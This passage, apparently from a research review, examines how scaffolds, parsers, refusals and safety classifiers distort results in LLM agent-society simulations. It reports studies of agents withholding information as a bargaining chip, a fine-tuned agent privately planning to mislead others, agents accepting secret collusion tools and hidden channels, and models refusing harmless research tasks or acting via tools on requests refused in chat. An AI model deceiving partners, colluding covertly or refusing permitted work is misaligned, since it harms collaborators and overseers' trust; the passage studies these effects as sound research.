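*MINDGAMES* acknowledges that the zero error rates for the prisoner's dilemma come at least partly from the scaffold. An entrant from the Odyssean team forfeited 77 of its 79 Colonel Blotto games in the final stage through invalid moves, but played 152 games of the prisoner's dilemma without a recorded error. It may have found the simpler format of the prisoner's dilemma easier, but the published error rates would be the same if many of its cooperative moves were unreadable replies recorded as cooperation.

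An agent's errors also affect its opponents' results. Another Colonel Blotto entrant, Corleone, won about 73 of 183 games, and 71 of its games ended with an opponent's forfeit. Nearly all of its wins therefore came from opponents who couldn't produce a legal move. In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked entrant among the smaller models made an error in only 4 of 130 games, but at least one of its opponents made an error in 129. The games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a normal game lasts eight to twelve.

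*MINDGAMES* proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a high rank reflects surviving other agents' mistakes more than strategic skill when more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that end early typically stop before half their expected length. The same caution applies to survivor counts in agent societies. In Secret Mafia, a player who twice casts an unreadable vote is out of the game, and a count of survivors alone would not distinguish that player from one who was murdered.

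Averages can hide a single bad run. In one task in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, no model's average rate of carried-forward estimates exceeded 3.2%, but one run with Qwen had a rate of 38%. In a second task, 23 of 135 runs produced no usable data. The parser for that task could also record the wrong number as a valid estimate, because it took the first whole number from 1 to 100 in the reply. For example, it would read "I weighed 3 options and chose 70" as an estimate of 3.

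### Knowing the rules without using them

An agent can lose track of a game and still produce correctly formatted moves. Pham and colleagues tested for this in a simulated race between AI companies. In each round, a company chooses a safe action, which moves it forward by 1, or an unsafe one, which moves it forward by 1.5. The leader at the end wins a prize, but its risk of losing everything rises with its share of unsafe choices.

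In the tests, an agent could recall the rules well and still do badly at keeping track of the race or calculating an expected payoff. Giving agents correct arithmetic could also change their later moves, although the rules stayed the same. An agent that loses track might take a risk because it wrongly thinks it is behind, and an observer who saw only its moves could easily call it reckless.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between knowledge and action in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Each of six players starts with 40 units and adds 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. If all six contribute equally and just meet the target, each keeps 20 units for certain, whereas if nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average,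 so the group gains from meeting the target only if p is above one half.

When the probability of catastrophe is zero (p = 0), contributions prevent nothing and are lost, yet four of the five models still contributed. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which of two strategies had the higher payoff at a given level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. Difficulty calculating payoffs is therefore a poor explanation for those models' behavior.

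The way the models read the task is a better explanation. In the original prompt, the pool was a "climate account", the group "must" reach the target, and the player had no stated goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Neutral wording alone did not have this effect. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk.

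The researchers looked for contributions that could help nobody. For instance, when five scripted partners never contribute, the pool can't reach 120, because the remaining player has only 40 units. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled, which concern for the group can't justify. The agents may have followed a habit or failed to add up the pool, whose running total the prompt didn't show.

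Researchers can also look for misunderstandings in agents' explanations. Tewolde and colleagues had a language model sort their agents' reasoning by motive, with a separate category for misunderstanding the rules. That category covers misunderstanding or confusion that an agent expresses, so the language model could miss an agent that is confidently wrong.

### Automating half of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues went further and changed what the agents in their office simulation had to do. Each task takes at least two rounds, one to request the missing pieces and one to submit the answer. In 20 rounds, ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). The study's scripted program averaged 204 because agents need fewer requests as the pieces spread.

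The researchers compared the ordinary simulation with two versions in which software did part of the work:

- With automatic requests, the software checks each round which pieces every agent lacks and asks all the listed holders for them. Agents decide whether to send what others have asked for, and they submit their own finished tasks.
- With automatic sharing, agents have to work out what they need and ask for it. The software immediately answers every request with the correct information, and the agents again submit their own tasks.

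Yadav and colleagues attribute a shortfall in the first version to poor cooperation and one in the second to poor competence. The table gives each model's output as a share of the 204-task ceiling. The last two columns, also from the version with automatic requests, help test that interpretation.

| Model | Ordinary simulation | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing | Requests answered, with automatic requests | Ready tasks submitted, with automatic requests |
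|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 61.7% | 42.6% |
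| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 86.7% | 55.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in the ordinary simulation, but for nearly opposite reasons. Flash reached 86.4% when software made the requests and only 25.6% when software answered them. Its agents would share what they had but were poor at asking for what they needed. o3 reached 94.9% when software did the sharing and 15.2% when its agents had to do it. A researcher who saw only the ordinary results might have blamed both failures on the models' social norms, which would clearly have been a mistake for Flash.

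### The case of o3-mini

The paper classes o3-mini, o3 and GPT-5-mini together as models that fail mainly because they withhold information, but that label fits o3-mini badly. In the ordinary simulation, its agents answered 94.6% of requests truthfully and submitted 95.4% of the tasks they had the pieces for. Automatic requests should have helped agents this willing to share, yet output fell from 103 tasks to 35.

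Part of the fall in output was unrelated to withholding. With automatic requests, o3-mini's agents submitted only 60.7% of their ready tasks. They completed 35 tasks, which implies that about 58 were ready, compared with 108 in the ordinary simulation. At their usual submission rate, they would have completed about 55. This may understate the loss, because an unsubmitted task also keeps the agent from receiving a new one.

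Automatic requests also give agents many more messages to handle. Each agent starts with 10 of the 100 pieces and needs eight for its two tasks, so it lacks about seven. The software therefore sends about 70 requests in the first round. It repeats requests for missing pieces every round, and as copies of a piece spread, it sends requests for that piece to several holders. For each completed task, o3-mini's agents exchanged 23 messages instead of 4. They may have overlooked requests, or their own finished tasks, among so many messages. The response rate may also exaggerate withholding, because once one holder has sent a piece, the others no longer need to.

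If o3-mini's agents were deliberately holding back, their private reasoning might show it. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes agents wrote each round for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's.

The response rates are uncertain. An appendix on the length of the simulation lists different rates for the ordinary set-up, with 70.5% instead of 94.6% for o3-mini and 15.8% instead of 77.0% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If 70.5% is right and comparable, o3-mini's agents answered a slightly larger share of requests after the change, and withholding explains even less of the fall.

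The paper's submission rates for 10 and 20 agents also measure different things. DeepSeek-R1's 89.6% with 10 agents is a share of ready tasks. Its 20.4% with 20 agents is exactly its 81.6 completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate ceiling for 20 agents, and the other figures for 20 agents match the same calculation. The paper nevertheless treats the difference as a collapse.

A cleaner test of willingness would have the software also submit finished tasks and send each request to only one holder, so that the agents would only have to send the requested pieces. An even simpler test would show an agent a single request for a piece it holds and give it nothing else to do.

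### Was o3 unwilling or mistaken?

The evidence of unwillingness is stronger for o3. Its agents could request and submit almost perfectly when software did the sharing, and in their notes they often described information as something to bargain with, in one case as "a great bargaining chip". The search for such language probably caught some innocent phrases, since it counted every use of "leverage", but it found no matches for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

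One note quoted in the paper, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need," suggests that the agent misunderstood the rules, because sending a piece of information never removes it from the sender. The full sample prompt in the paper tells agents to "transfer" information and doesn't say that they keep a copy, although they could work this out from their own lists of pieces. If o3's agents thought that sharing meant giving something up, some of their reluctance came from misreading the rules. One note can't show how common that belief was, but telling agents in the prompt that they keep what they send would test this explanation.

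Yadav and colleagues also tried three changes to the ordinary simulation. The first added explicit instructions to request everything needed, send information to anyone who asks and submit tasks as soon as possible. The second paid agents $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information they truthfully shared. The third, limited visibility, hid public system messages, other agents' revenues and the agent's own past notes. The table shows how each change affected output.

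| Model | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |

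Explicit instructions raised o3's output by 82.6%, from 34 tasks to 63, without any new reward. This suggests that o3 had failed partly because of how it interpreted the goal of maximising revenue. Its agents answered slightly fewer requests than before (56.5%, down from 60.1%), but the share of ready tasks they submitted rose from 44.6% to 73.3%. Dividing output by that share implies that the number of ready tasks rose by only about 11%, so most of the improvement came from submitting more of the tasks that were ready.

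The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks, and sharing did improve. The response rate rose to 68.6%, and the number of ready tasks rose by about two-thirds. This is consistent with agents that were reluctant to share until offered a small payment, whether they wanted an advantage over their colleagues or wrongly thought that sharing had a cost. But the percentage of ready tasks that were submitted also rose, to 77.4%, although the bonus paid nothing for submitting. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half of the ceiling.

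The treatments don't separate the models as neatly as the paper's labels imply. o3-mini and GPT-5-mini both gained more from explicit instructions than from the bonus, but they should have gained more from the bonus if instructions help agents that lack competence and bonuses help agents that lack willingness. The paper lists GPT-5-mini as uncooperative after the automation experiment and as limited by competence after this one. The instructions also don't test competence alone, because one of the three is to share.

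Limited visibility is the hardest change to interpret. Yadav and colleagues suggest that hiding other agents' revenues reduced rivalry among some models. But the change also removed the agents' old notes and shortened the prompt, and the last section showed that changing the visible history can alter behaviour by itself. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, from 12 tasks to 25, but this was still only 12% of the ceiling. Claude's output fell by 15%, but this fall is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for its output with and without the change overlap.

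### Competence in one world and another

GPT-5-mini's agents reached 95.3% of the ceiling when software did the sharing, so they could plan requests and submit work reliably. In Emergence World, the simulated town, GPT-5-mini's agents died within a week and never voted. The results are compatible because the tasks are very different. The office prompt shows an example of every action and lists who holds each piece, whereas agents in the town had to discover many of their tools while keeping their energy up.

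The scaffold can affect a score as much as the task does. In the Secret Mafia contest, a team called Phoebus reported that its GPT-5-mini agent won 15% of games with a minimal prompt. When the team split the work between one agent that assessed the situation and another that chose the action, the win rate rose to 70%, with no invalid moves. The underlying model was the same, so a low score with one scaffold doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

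Researchers therefore need to test competence in the environment they are studying. For the town, they could place one agent there alone, with little energy and enough credits to recharge, and see whether it goes home in time. They could also have software recharge every agent, as in the automation experiment. If GPT-5-mini's agents then held votes and passed laws, their earlier inactivity would look like a failure to manage energy. If the agents survived but still never voted, researchers could next check whether they were able to find the town hall and use the voting tool when asked directly.

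## Refusals and how they enter the record

An agent may also fail to act because its model, or a filter around the model, refuses a request from the simulation. A formatting error such as a missing bracket can spoil any kind of action, but models mostly refuse requests that look harmful. Refusals therefore tend to remove threats, thefts and attacks from a society's record while leaving its trades and votes in place.

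### Five kinds of refusal

Suppose an agent plays a thief who can rob a neighbour, threaten the neighbour or wait. The table shows what can happen when the model refuses the robbery or its filter blocks it.

| Kind of refusal | What the scaffold receives | What the record may show |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A sentence declining to take part | A missed turn or a default move |
| Leaving the role | An assistant's comment on why theft is wrong | A missed turn, or a speech by the thief |
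| Milder substitute | A legal move, such as waiting | A peaceful choice |
| Block by an outside filter | An empty or cut-off reply | A missed turn, a default move or missing data |
| Hand-over to another model | A legal move from the other model | A choice by the original model |

Programs can misfile even open refusals. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran classic psychology experiments on language models with a program that at first classified refusals as unreadable replies. The program was searching for phrases with straight apostrophes, but the refusals contained curly ones. This error hid the main result of one experiment until Bose fixed it.

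When a model avoids an action by choosing a milder one, the list of moves doesn't show whether it refused. A thief who waits instead of robbing a neighbour may have done so because the model wouldn't portray a robbery, because the character felt sorry for the neighbour or because a guard was nearby. Studies of chat replies face a similar problem. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human annotators counted a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. In a simulation, annotators could read an agent's reasoning alongside its move.

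The rule for handling missing moves determines whether a refusal to attack is recorded as peace. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Suppose a game can last ten periods and an agent refuses in the third, when it would otherwise have attacked. If the scaffold fills in "do nothing" and no attack follows, the record shows ten peaceful periods instead of two peaceful periods followed by an attack. If the scaffold repeats the prompt until it gets a legal move, the refusal disappears from the results. If the researchers discard the game, their data contain only games in which nobody refused.

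### Filters and substitute models

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists six recent Claude models with safety classifiers, which are filters that can block a request. A blocked request returns a successful response, usually with no content, and with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Simulation code that checks only for errors would miss the block and pass an empty reply to the parser. Sometimes the classifier stops the model after it has started writing, and a parser could then mistake the fragment for a finished move.

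A model's own refusal and a block by a classifier can be recorded with the same reason for stopping. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a separate category field shows which classifier blocked a request. Researchers who save only the reason for stopping can't tell the two apart later. The label can also differ between programs. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a final refusal as "content_filter", so a search of its logs for "refusal" could miss it.

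The categories include cyberattacks, biological harm, and requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Anthropic lists common triggers for the last category, including a field called "reasoning" or "thinking" in a structured reply, private notes, and a running log of the model's reasoning. Agent scaffolds often include these. The attack game above requires a "reasoning" field and shows agents their "private past reasoning". A society of agents that keep such notes could lose turns to refusals even if its members are peaceful.

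Researchers can also have Anthropic's service pass a blocked request to another model. If a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it. The response includes the name of the model that answered, but if the scaffold saves only the move, the record will attribute that move to Fable 5.

After a classifier blocks a request, the service can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. If an agent makes 30 decisions in one conversation during that hour and a classifier blocks the tenth, the substitute, Opus 4.8, could make that decision and the remaining 20. Because classifiers react to requests that look dangerous, the substitute would be most likely to take over when the society was in conflict. If the substitute is overloaded, the service returns the refusal instead, so a busy simulation may record refusals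 that a smaller one would not.

### A refusal that looked like stubbornness

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which refusals produced a misleading social result. In one of several environments used to test agents, an agent tries to change a simulated user's mind. The model playing the user starts with a position on an issue, considers the agent's argument, and reports its reply and new stance. The agent's reward depends on how far the stance moves.

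When Claude Opus 5 played the user, it refused all 672 turns. The environment replaced each refusal with a stock sentence about having trouble understanding the argument, left the stance unchanged and gave the agent no reward. All five versions of the agent therefore scored zero, compared with 9 to 13 when Kimi K3 played the user and 45 to 69 when GPT-5.6 did. Phan and colleagues warn that the zeros don't measure the agents' ability, though anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that Opus 5 was the hardest of the three to persuade.

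The paper doesn't explain the refusals, but the topics seem an unlikely cause. Its published example is about whether expensive anti-ageing therapies should be available, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the identical prompt. The format is a likelier cause, because the prompt specifies a structured reply with a field called "thought", which resembles the triggers in Anthropic's guide. The guide doesn't list Sonnet 5 among the models with classifiers, which fits this explanation. Rerunning the test without the "thought" field would show whether this is correct.

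Filters can also stop a model that referees a simulated world. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to predict how an environment would respond to an action, a task much like a referee's. Four Claude models refused many of the 1,632 items, and no other model refused any.

| Model | Share of items refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% |
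| Claude Opus 5 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% |

Anthropic gave possible cyber harm as the reason for more than 99% of these refusals, although its classifiers can also block harmless work such as routine IT administration. Opus 5.5 refused 56% of the items about code and 16% of those about games.

For two of the models, refusals were also more common when the answer depended on an event far back in the history. Opus 5 refused 73% of the items in which the deciding event was more than 40 turns back, compared with 41% of the others. Most of the long items were similar audits, so the type of task may explain the difference. If length is responsible instead, agents in a long-running society could refuse more as their histories grow, and their behaviour would seem to change over time.

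### How often models refuse

Bose's experiment on group loyalty gives unusually detailed figures on how refusals varied with prompt wording. GPT-OSS-120B had to divide points between members of its own group and another group. The groups were either fans of the painters Klee and Kandinsky, as in the original human study, or were formed by coin flip and given nonsense names. Some prompts named the psychology experiment, and some gave the model a one-sentence personality. The table shows how often it refused, with each figure based on 160 trials.

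| Groups and prompt | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters, experiment not named | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Painters, experiment named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Nonsense names, experiment not named | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Nonsense names, experiment named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Either personality made refusals much rarer, so researchers who simplify a simulation by removing its characters may get more refusals. Naming the experiment had opposite effects on the two kinds of group, perhaps because it made clear that the task with nonsense names was a harmless exercise.

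These refusals also affect the measure of favouritism, which Bose could calculate only from the trials the model answered. In the setting with the most refusals, counting each refused trial as an equal split would lower the measure by 24%. Bose doesn't know how the model would have divided the points in those trials, so treats the refusals as the main finding.

Refusals in strategic games can depend on how the prompt presents the game. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had models write strategies for a social dilemma and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write aggressive ones under some framings. A tournament without the refused strategies would make Claude look less aggressive than one that included them.

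Refusal in one setting does not reliably predict refusal in another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares five models in several settings, including one that involves training a model to report contentment. Refusals were concentrated in settings where the researchers thought refusing would hinder safety research little. In the two settings where they thought it would hinder research most, only Kimi refused or redirected the request, less than 1% of the time.

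Much of the data on refusals comes from chat. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the share of requests that models fully or partly answered ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning. Filters blocked another 2% of cases, which appeared as errors. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts and found that models often refused a request in text but carried it out when they could call a tool. In some cases, a model carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A high refusal rate in chat therefore doesn't show that a model's agents will decline to steal in a simulated town.

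No agent-society study appears to report how often each model refused to play, broken down by prompt wording. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a multi-agent simulation in 16 languages, reports refusals, but these seem to be characters refusing one another within the story. When the story forced characters into intimacy, 74% refused in Japanese and 37% in English under the same alignment condition. The characters were still taking part, so these figures don't show how often a model declined its role. Without refusal rates for the models themselves, nobody can tell whether refusals contributed to the absence of crime in Claude's town in Emergence World.

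### Cooperation in models with weakened refusals

Researchers can also study the effect of refusals by comparing a model with a modified version that refuses less. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* includes two such pairs, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, among its nine open-weight models. The simulation places 625 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma with about four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 7 points each, a defector earns 10 against a cooperator, and players otherwise earn nothing.

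The researchers report that the modified versions had "systematically altered" patterns of cooperation, but they don't say in the text whether cooperation rose or fell in either pair, or by how much. They show each model's average only in a chart, without numbers. The results suggest that the modification affected cooperation, but give no estimate that others could use to adjust a comparison between companies' models.

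Each pair shares its original training, which removes many of the usual differences between models, but others may remain. The label of the modified 70B model includes "IQ4 XS", a compressed format that stores each weight in roughly four bits. The original's label names no format, but it may also have been compressed, because the software that ran the models often supplies compressed versions by default. The researchers don't report testing whether the modified models lost any reasoning skill, and they don't count refusals in either version. They ran most tests only once per condition, so part of the change could be due to chance.

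The scaffold treats an unusable reply as a choice to cooperate, which could also have created a difference. If an original model failed to give a usable answer in 5% of decisions and cooperated in 30% of the rest, its recorded cooperation rate would be 33.5%. A modified version that always answered and also cooperated 30% of the time would seem less cooperative. The researchers saw no such failures in Llama 4, the model they used for their main experiments, but they don't give failure rates for the two pairs.

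However, refusals may have had little to do with the change. The agents choose between two colours, green for cooperation and brown for defection, and the prompt doesn't mention harming anyone, so a model has little reason to refuse. If cooperation still changed across repeated runs, the modification probably affected more than refusals, perhaps the model's willingness to please or its ability to follow the payoffs.

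### Setting bounds on refused decisions

Even with a complete log of refusals, researchers must decide how to count them. Suppose two models each face 1,000 decisions in which they could attack. Model A refuses 200 decisions and attacks in 300 of the other 800. Model B never refuses and attacks in 400.

| How refusals count | Model A's attack rate | Model B's attack rate | More aggressive model |
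|---|---|---|---|
| As peaceful choices | 300/1,000 = 30% | 40% | B |
| Not at all | 300/800 = 37.5% | 40% | B |
| As attacks | 500/1,000 = 50% | 40% | A |

Let q be the share of refused decisions in which model A would have attacked if it had answered. Its attack rate would then be

(300 + 200q) / 1,000

This equals B's rate when q is one half. The log doesn't reveal q, so it can't show which model is more inclined to attack.

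Leaving out the refusals means assuming that model A would have attacked in 37.5% of them, the same rate as when it answered. The true share is probably higher if the model tends to refuse when an attack is the obvious move. Researchers could estimate it by rewording the prompts until the model answers, though the new wording might also change its choices.

If a model attacks *a* times and refuses *r* times in *n* decisions, its attack rate lies between *a*/*n* and (*a* + *r*)/*n*. When two models' ranges don't overlap, their order stays the same however the researchers count refusals. The width of each range is the refusal rate, *r*/*n*, so the range spans 2 percentage points for a model that refuses 2% of decisions and 40 points for one that refuses 40%.

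Claude Opus 5.5's score in *GlobeBench* depends heavily on how refusals are counted. The model answered 430 of the 1,632 items correctly and refused 675. Saban and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so it scored 26% and came third. Without the refused items, it would have scored 45%, second to GPT-6 Astra's 50%. If it had answered all the refused items correctly, it would have scored 68% and come first. Saban and colleagues warn against comparing the 45% with other models' scores, because Opus 5.5 may have refused harder or easier items than average.

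The best way to count refusals also depends on the question. Model A's rate is 30% if researchers want to know how many attacks took place, because a refused attack hurts nobody. The full range of 30% to 50% is a better estimate of how its agents would behave if they always answered, though it leaves out any retaliation that the refused attacks would have provoked.

### Confound or part of the culture?

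Some researchers think refusals express a model's values. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes them as carrying moral judgments that a system learned or that its developers built in. On this view, a society whose agents won't fight resembles a community of pacifists, and removing the refusals would remove part of the culture being studied.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents in competitive games would accept secret tools that gave them an unfair advantage, such as a hidden communication channel. The researchers examined 40 explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for refusing the tools and 40 from GPT-4.1 for accepting them. Of Claude's explanations, 37.5% appealed to the spirit of fair play, while 52.5% of GPT-4.1's described the tool as a tactical advantage. The researchers conclude that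 Claude's refusals were not due to missing the strategic benefit. Declining the tool was also a legitimate choice in the game, so refusing looks more like following a norm than failing to play. But these explanations may not show what caused the models' choices.

Refusals are arguably a confound because they may reveal little about the norms in a model's pretraining text. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that refusals of politically sensitive requests didn't depend on a model's size. Llama 8B was the most likely to refuse completely, while OLMo 7B, which is similar in size, was the most likely to comply. The researchers attribute such differences to developers' safety methods. Two models could therefore learn the same norms from the same books and still refuse at very different rates.

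Refusals also don't always behave like a settled norm. In Bose's experiment, one sentence about personality cut the refusal rate from 23.8% to about 2%. Human norms depend on context too, but it is hard to see why agreeable and disagreeable people would both be so much more willing to divide points than someone with no stated personality. The gap between chat and tool use is even harder to reconcile with a norm, because an agent that refuses to help with a theft in text but steals through a tool doesn't have an effective norm against stealing.

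The disagreement is easier to resolve for some kinds of refusal than others. Outside filters are a confound because a company can decide which products have them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has the safety classifiers and Mythos 5 does not. A move by a substitute model is also a confound because it comes from different weights.

The model's own refusals come from its training, so removing them and presenting the result as the model's true character would be misleading. But they may come mostly from assistant training, which would make them weak evidence about the culture in its pretraining text. Researchers can report refusals separately and look at how agents behave in the roles they accept. If two societies have different theft rates only because one model refuses to play thieves, training may well be the cause, but the difference doesn't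 show that the models' other characters would treat their neighbours differently.

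## Changing the training text while ability stays nearly fixed

If a model's inherited culture can make its society more or less cooperative, changing the model's training text should change the society even when the model's ability stays the same. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on different text, checking that the copies score about equally on ability tests, and putting them in the same simulation. The copies share their size, their developer and nearly all of their training, which removes most of the confounds found in comparisons between different companies' models.

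Liu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *The Memory Curse*, and other researchers published several related ones in 2026. These experiments show that training text can greatly change social behaviour while measured ability stays similar, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary web text causes the differences between companies' models.

### Teaching Mistral-7B to look ahead

In Liu and colleagues' games, the agents that kept cooperating despite a long history of past rounds wrote more about the future than the agents that stopped. This reasoning might have caused the cooperation or merely accompanied it. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral-7B, which had cooperated less with a long history than with a short one in all four games.

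The training text came only from the public goods game. Six models had played it at various history lengths, and each trace contains an agent's written reasoning and the move that followed. A keyword search discarded about 28% of the traces for lacking phrases such as "long-term" and "mutual benefit". Llama-3.3-70B then scored 12,000 of the remaining traces for forward-looking reasoning, coherence and specific use of the game's history. Liu and colleagues kept only the high-scoring traces and thinned out near-duplicates, which left 1,751 for training and 92 for checking its progress. The table shows how often Mistral's agents cooperated when 80 rounds were visible to them.

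| Game | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

Cooperation also rose after training when agents saw only two past rounds. In the trust game, for example, it rose from 37.8% to 92.1%. The training therefore did more than protect agents from the effects of a long record.

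In the traveler's dilemma, with 5, 20 or 40 visible rounds, cooperation collapsed in one or two of eight runs as the agents undercut each other's claims. At 20 rounds, the average cooperation rate was 74.4%, with a standard deviation of 45 points. No such collapse is apparent at 80 rounds, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the 80-round result also comes from eight runs. If it comes from three, as in the main experiment, there is about a two-thirds chance that a collapse affecting one run in eight would not appear.

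### Which abilities stayed the same

Fine-tuning barely changed Mistral's scores on general tests. The fine-tuned model solved 35.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, up from 33.0%, and answered 48.2% of the knowledge questions in TriviaQA, down from 48.9%. It scored 33.8% on the coding test MBPP, down from 34.2%. Another coding test, HumanEval, is uninformative here because the original model solved only 2.4% of its problems, so its score could hardly fall. A general gain in ability is a poor explanation for social changes of 15 to 79 points.

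A narrower gain in ability is harder to rule out. Training on text that works through future consequences could teach a model that steady contributions raise the long-run payoff it is meant to maximise. The model would then be better at pursuing its existing goal without having learned a new norm about sharing. Tests of school mathematics and trivia wouldn't detect this improvement.

Testing the fine-tuned agents with scripted partners that never contribute, like those in Huynh and colleagues' disaster game, could help show whether the agents learned to calculate long-run payoffs or learned a habit of generosity. An agent that calculates payoffs should soon stop contributing, whereas a habitually generous one might continue. The fine-tuned agents played copies of themselves, and nearly all of those copies cooperated, so we can't tell from the published results which they had learned.

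### Cooperation was in the training text

Liu and colleagues selected traces by their style of reasoning, without regard to the moves. Yet 98% of the traces that met their standard for forward-looking reasoning ended in cooperation. By comparison, the seven models in the main experiment contributed about 51% of the time on average in ordinary play with 80 visible rounds. Mistral was therefore trained on roughly 1,700 examples of an agent contributing, and could have learned to cooperate from the moves alone.

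The researchers acknowledge this problem but argue that the transfer to other games makes simple copying of a move less likely. Their argument works well for the traveler's dilemma. The training text used "A0" as the code for contributing, but in the traveler's dilemma "A0" means the lowest claim and "A3" means full cooperation. In the trust game, "A0" also means cooperation, so a habit of choosing that code could have produced some of the rise from 34.8% to 100%. The traveler's dilemma therefore provides the better evidence of transfer, although its runs were unstable.

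Fine-tuning may also have restored behaviour that Mistral already had. The original model always contributed to the public good when the prompt told it not to explain itself, so the new text may mainly have stopped written reasoning from leading it to withhold contributions. This doesn't explain the result in the traveler's dilemma, where the original model averaged only about 3.1 points a round without written reasoning, against 5 for full cooperation.

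A useful control would be another copy of Mistral trained on equally coherent traces in which forward-looking reasoning led to cooperation and defection equally often. Liu and colleagues don't describe one. Without it, the experiment shows that training text can make a society cooperate, but not whether the reasoning or the examples of cooperation caused it. Either could count as inherited culture, since human stories also pass on norms by showing people following them.

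### Changing only the motives in a text

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used better-matched texts about everyday uses of AI assistants instead of games. They began with 1,625 scenarios based on public reports of how people use AI. For each planned document, a language model wrote four versions that differed in the users' main motive. In one set of policy briefs, for example, researchers use AI to review the scientific literature. In the prosocial version, they want to help the public. In the antisocial version, they want to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the other two versions, they want to advance their careers honestly or just to finish the task.

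Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set of 12,358 documents. All the copies received similar amounts of text on the same subjects, so extra training in itself can't explain the differences between them. They describe the four groups' benchmark scores as "broadly similar".

The researchers ran a 12-month simulation in which five agents shared a resource, much like the fishery in GovSim. When one antisocial agent joined four agents that otherwise managed the resource sustainably, all 15 groups exhausted it. In the first month of every run, the antisocial agent privately planned to mislead the others. With a prosocial agent in its place, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. This is strong evidence that the text a model is trained on can affect a whole group, although the 15 groups involved at most three separately trained antisocial models.

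In the same study's trust games, a single model made one decision about a partner described in the prompt. The model had $10 and could send any part of it to the partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner could return some of it. Given a record of ten exchanges in which the partner returned little, the antisocial models sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The models seem to have learned to distrust people, because if the training had only damaged their ability to read the record, they should have treated the person and the device alike.

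Other results fit less well. When there was no record, both the prosocial and antisocial versions of Qwen sent more than the original model. Kumar and colleagues repeated the study with OLMo-3.1-32B. The antisocial version sent strangers $1.1, the original $2.3 and the prosocial version $3.4. But antisocial OLMo expected a slightly larger return than prosocial OLMo did, so its expectations can't explain why it sent less.

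### A population of retrained traders

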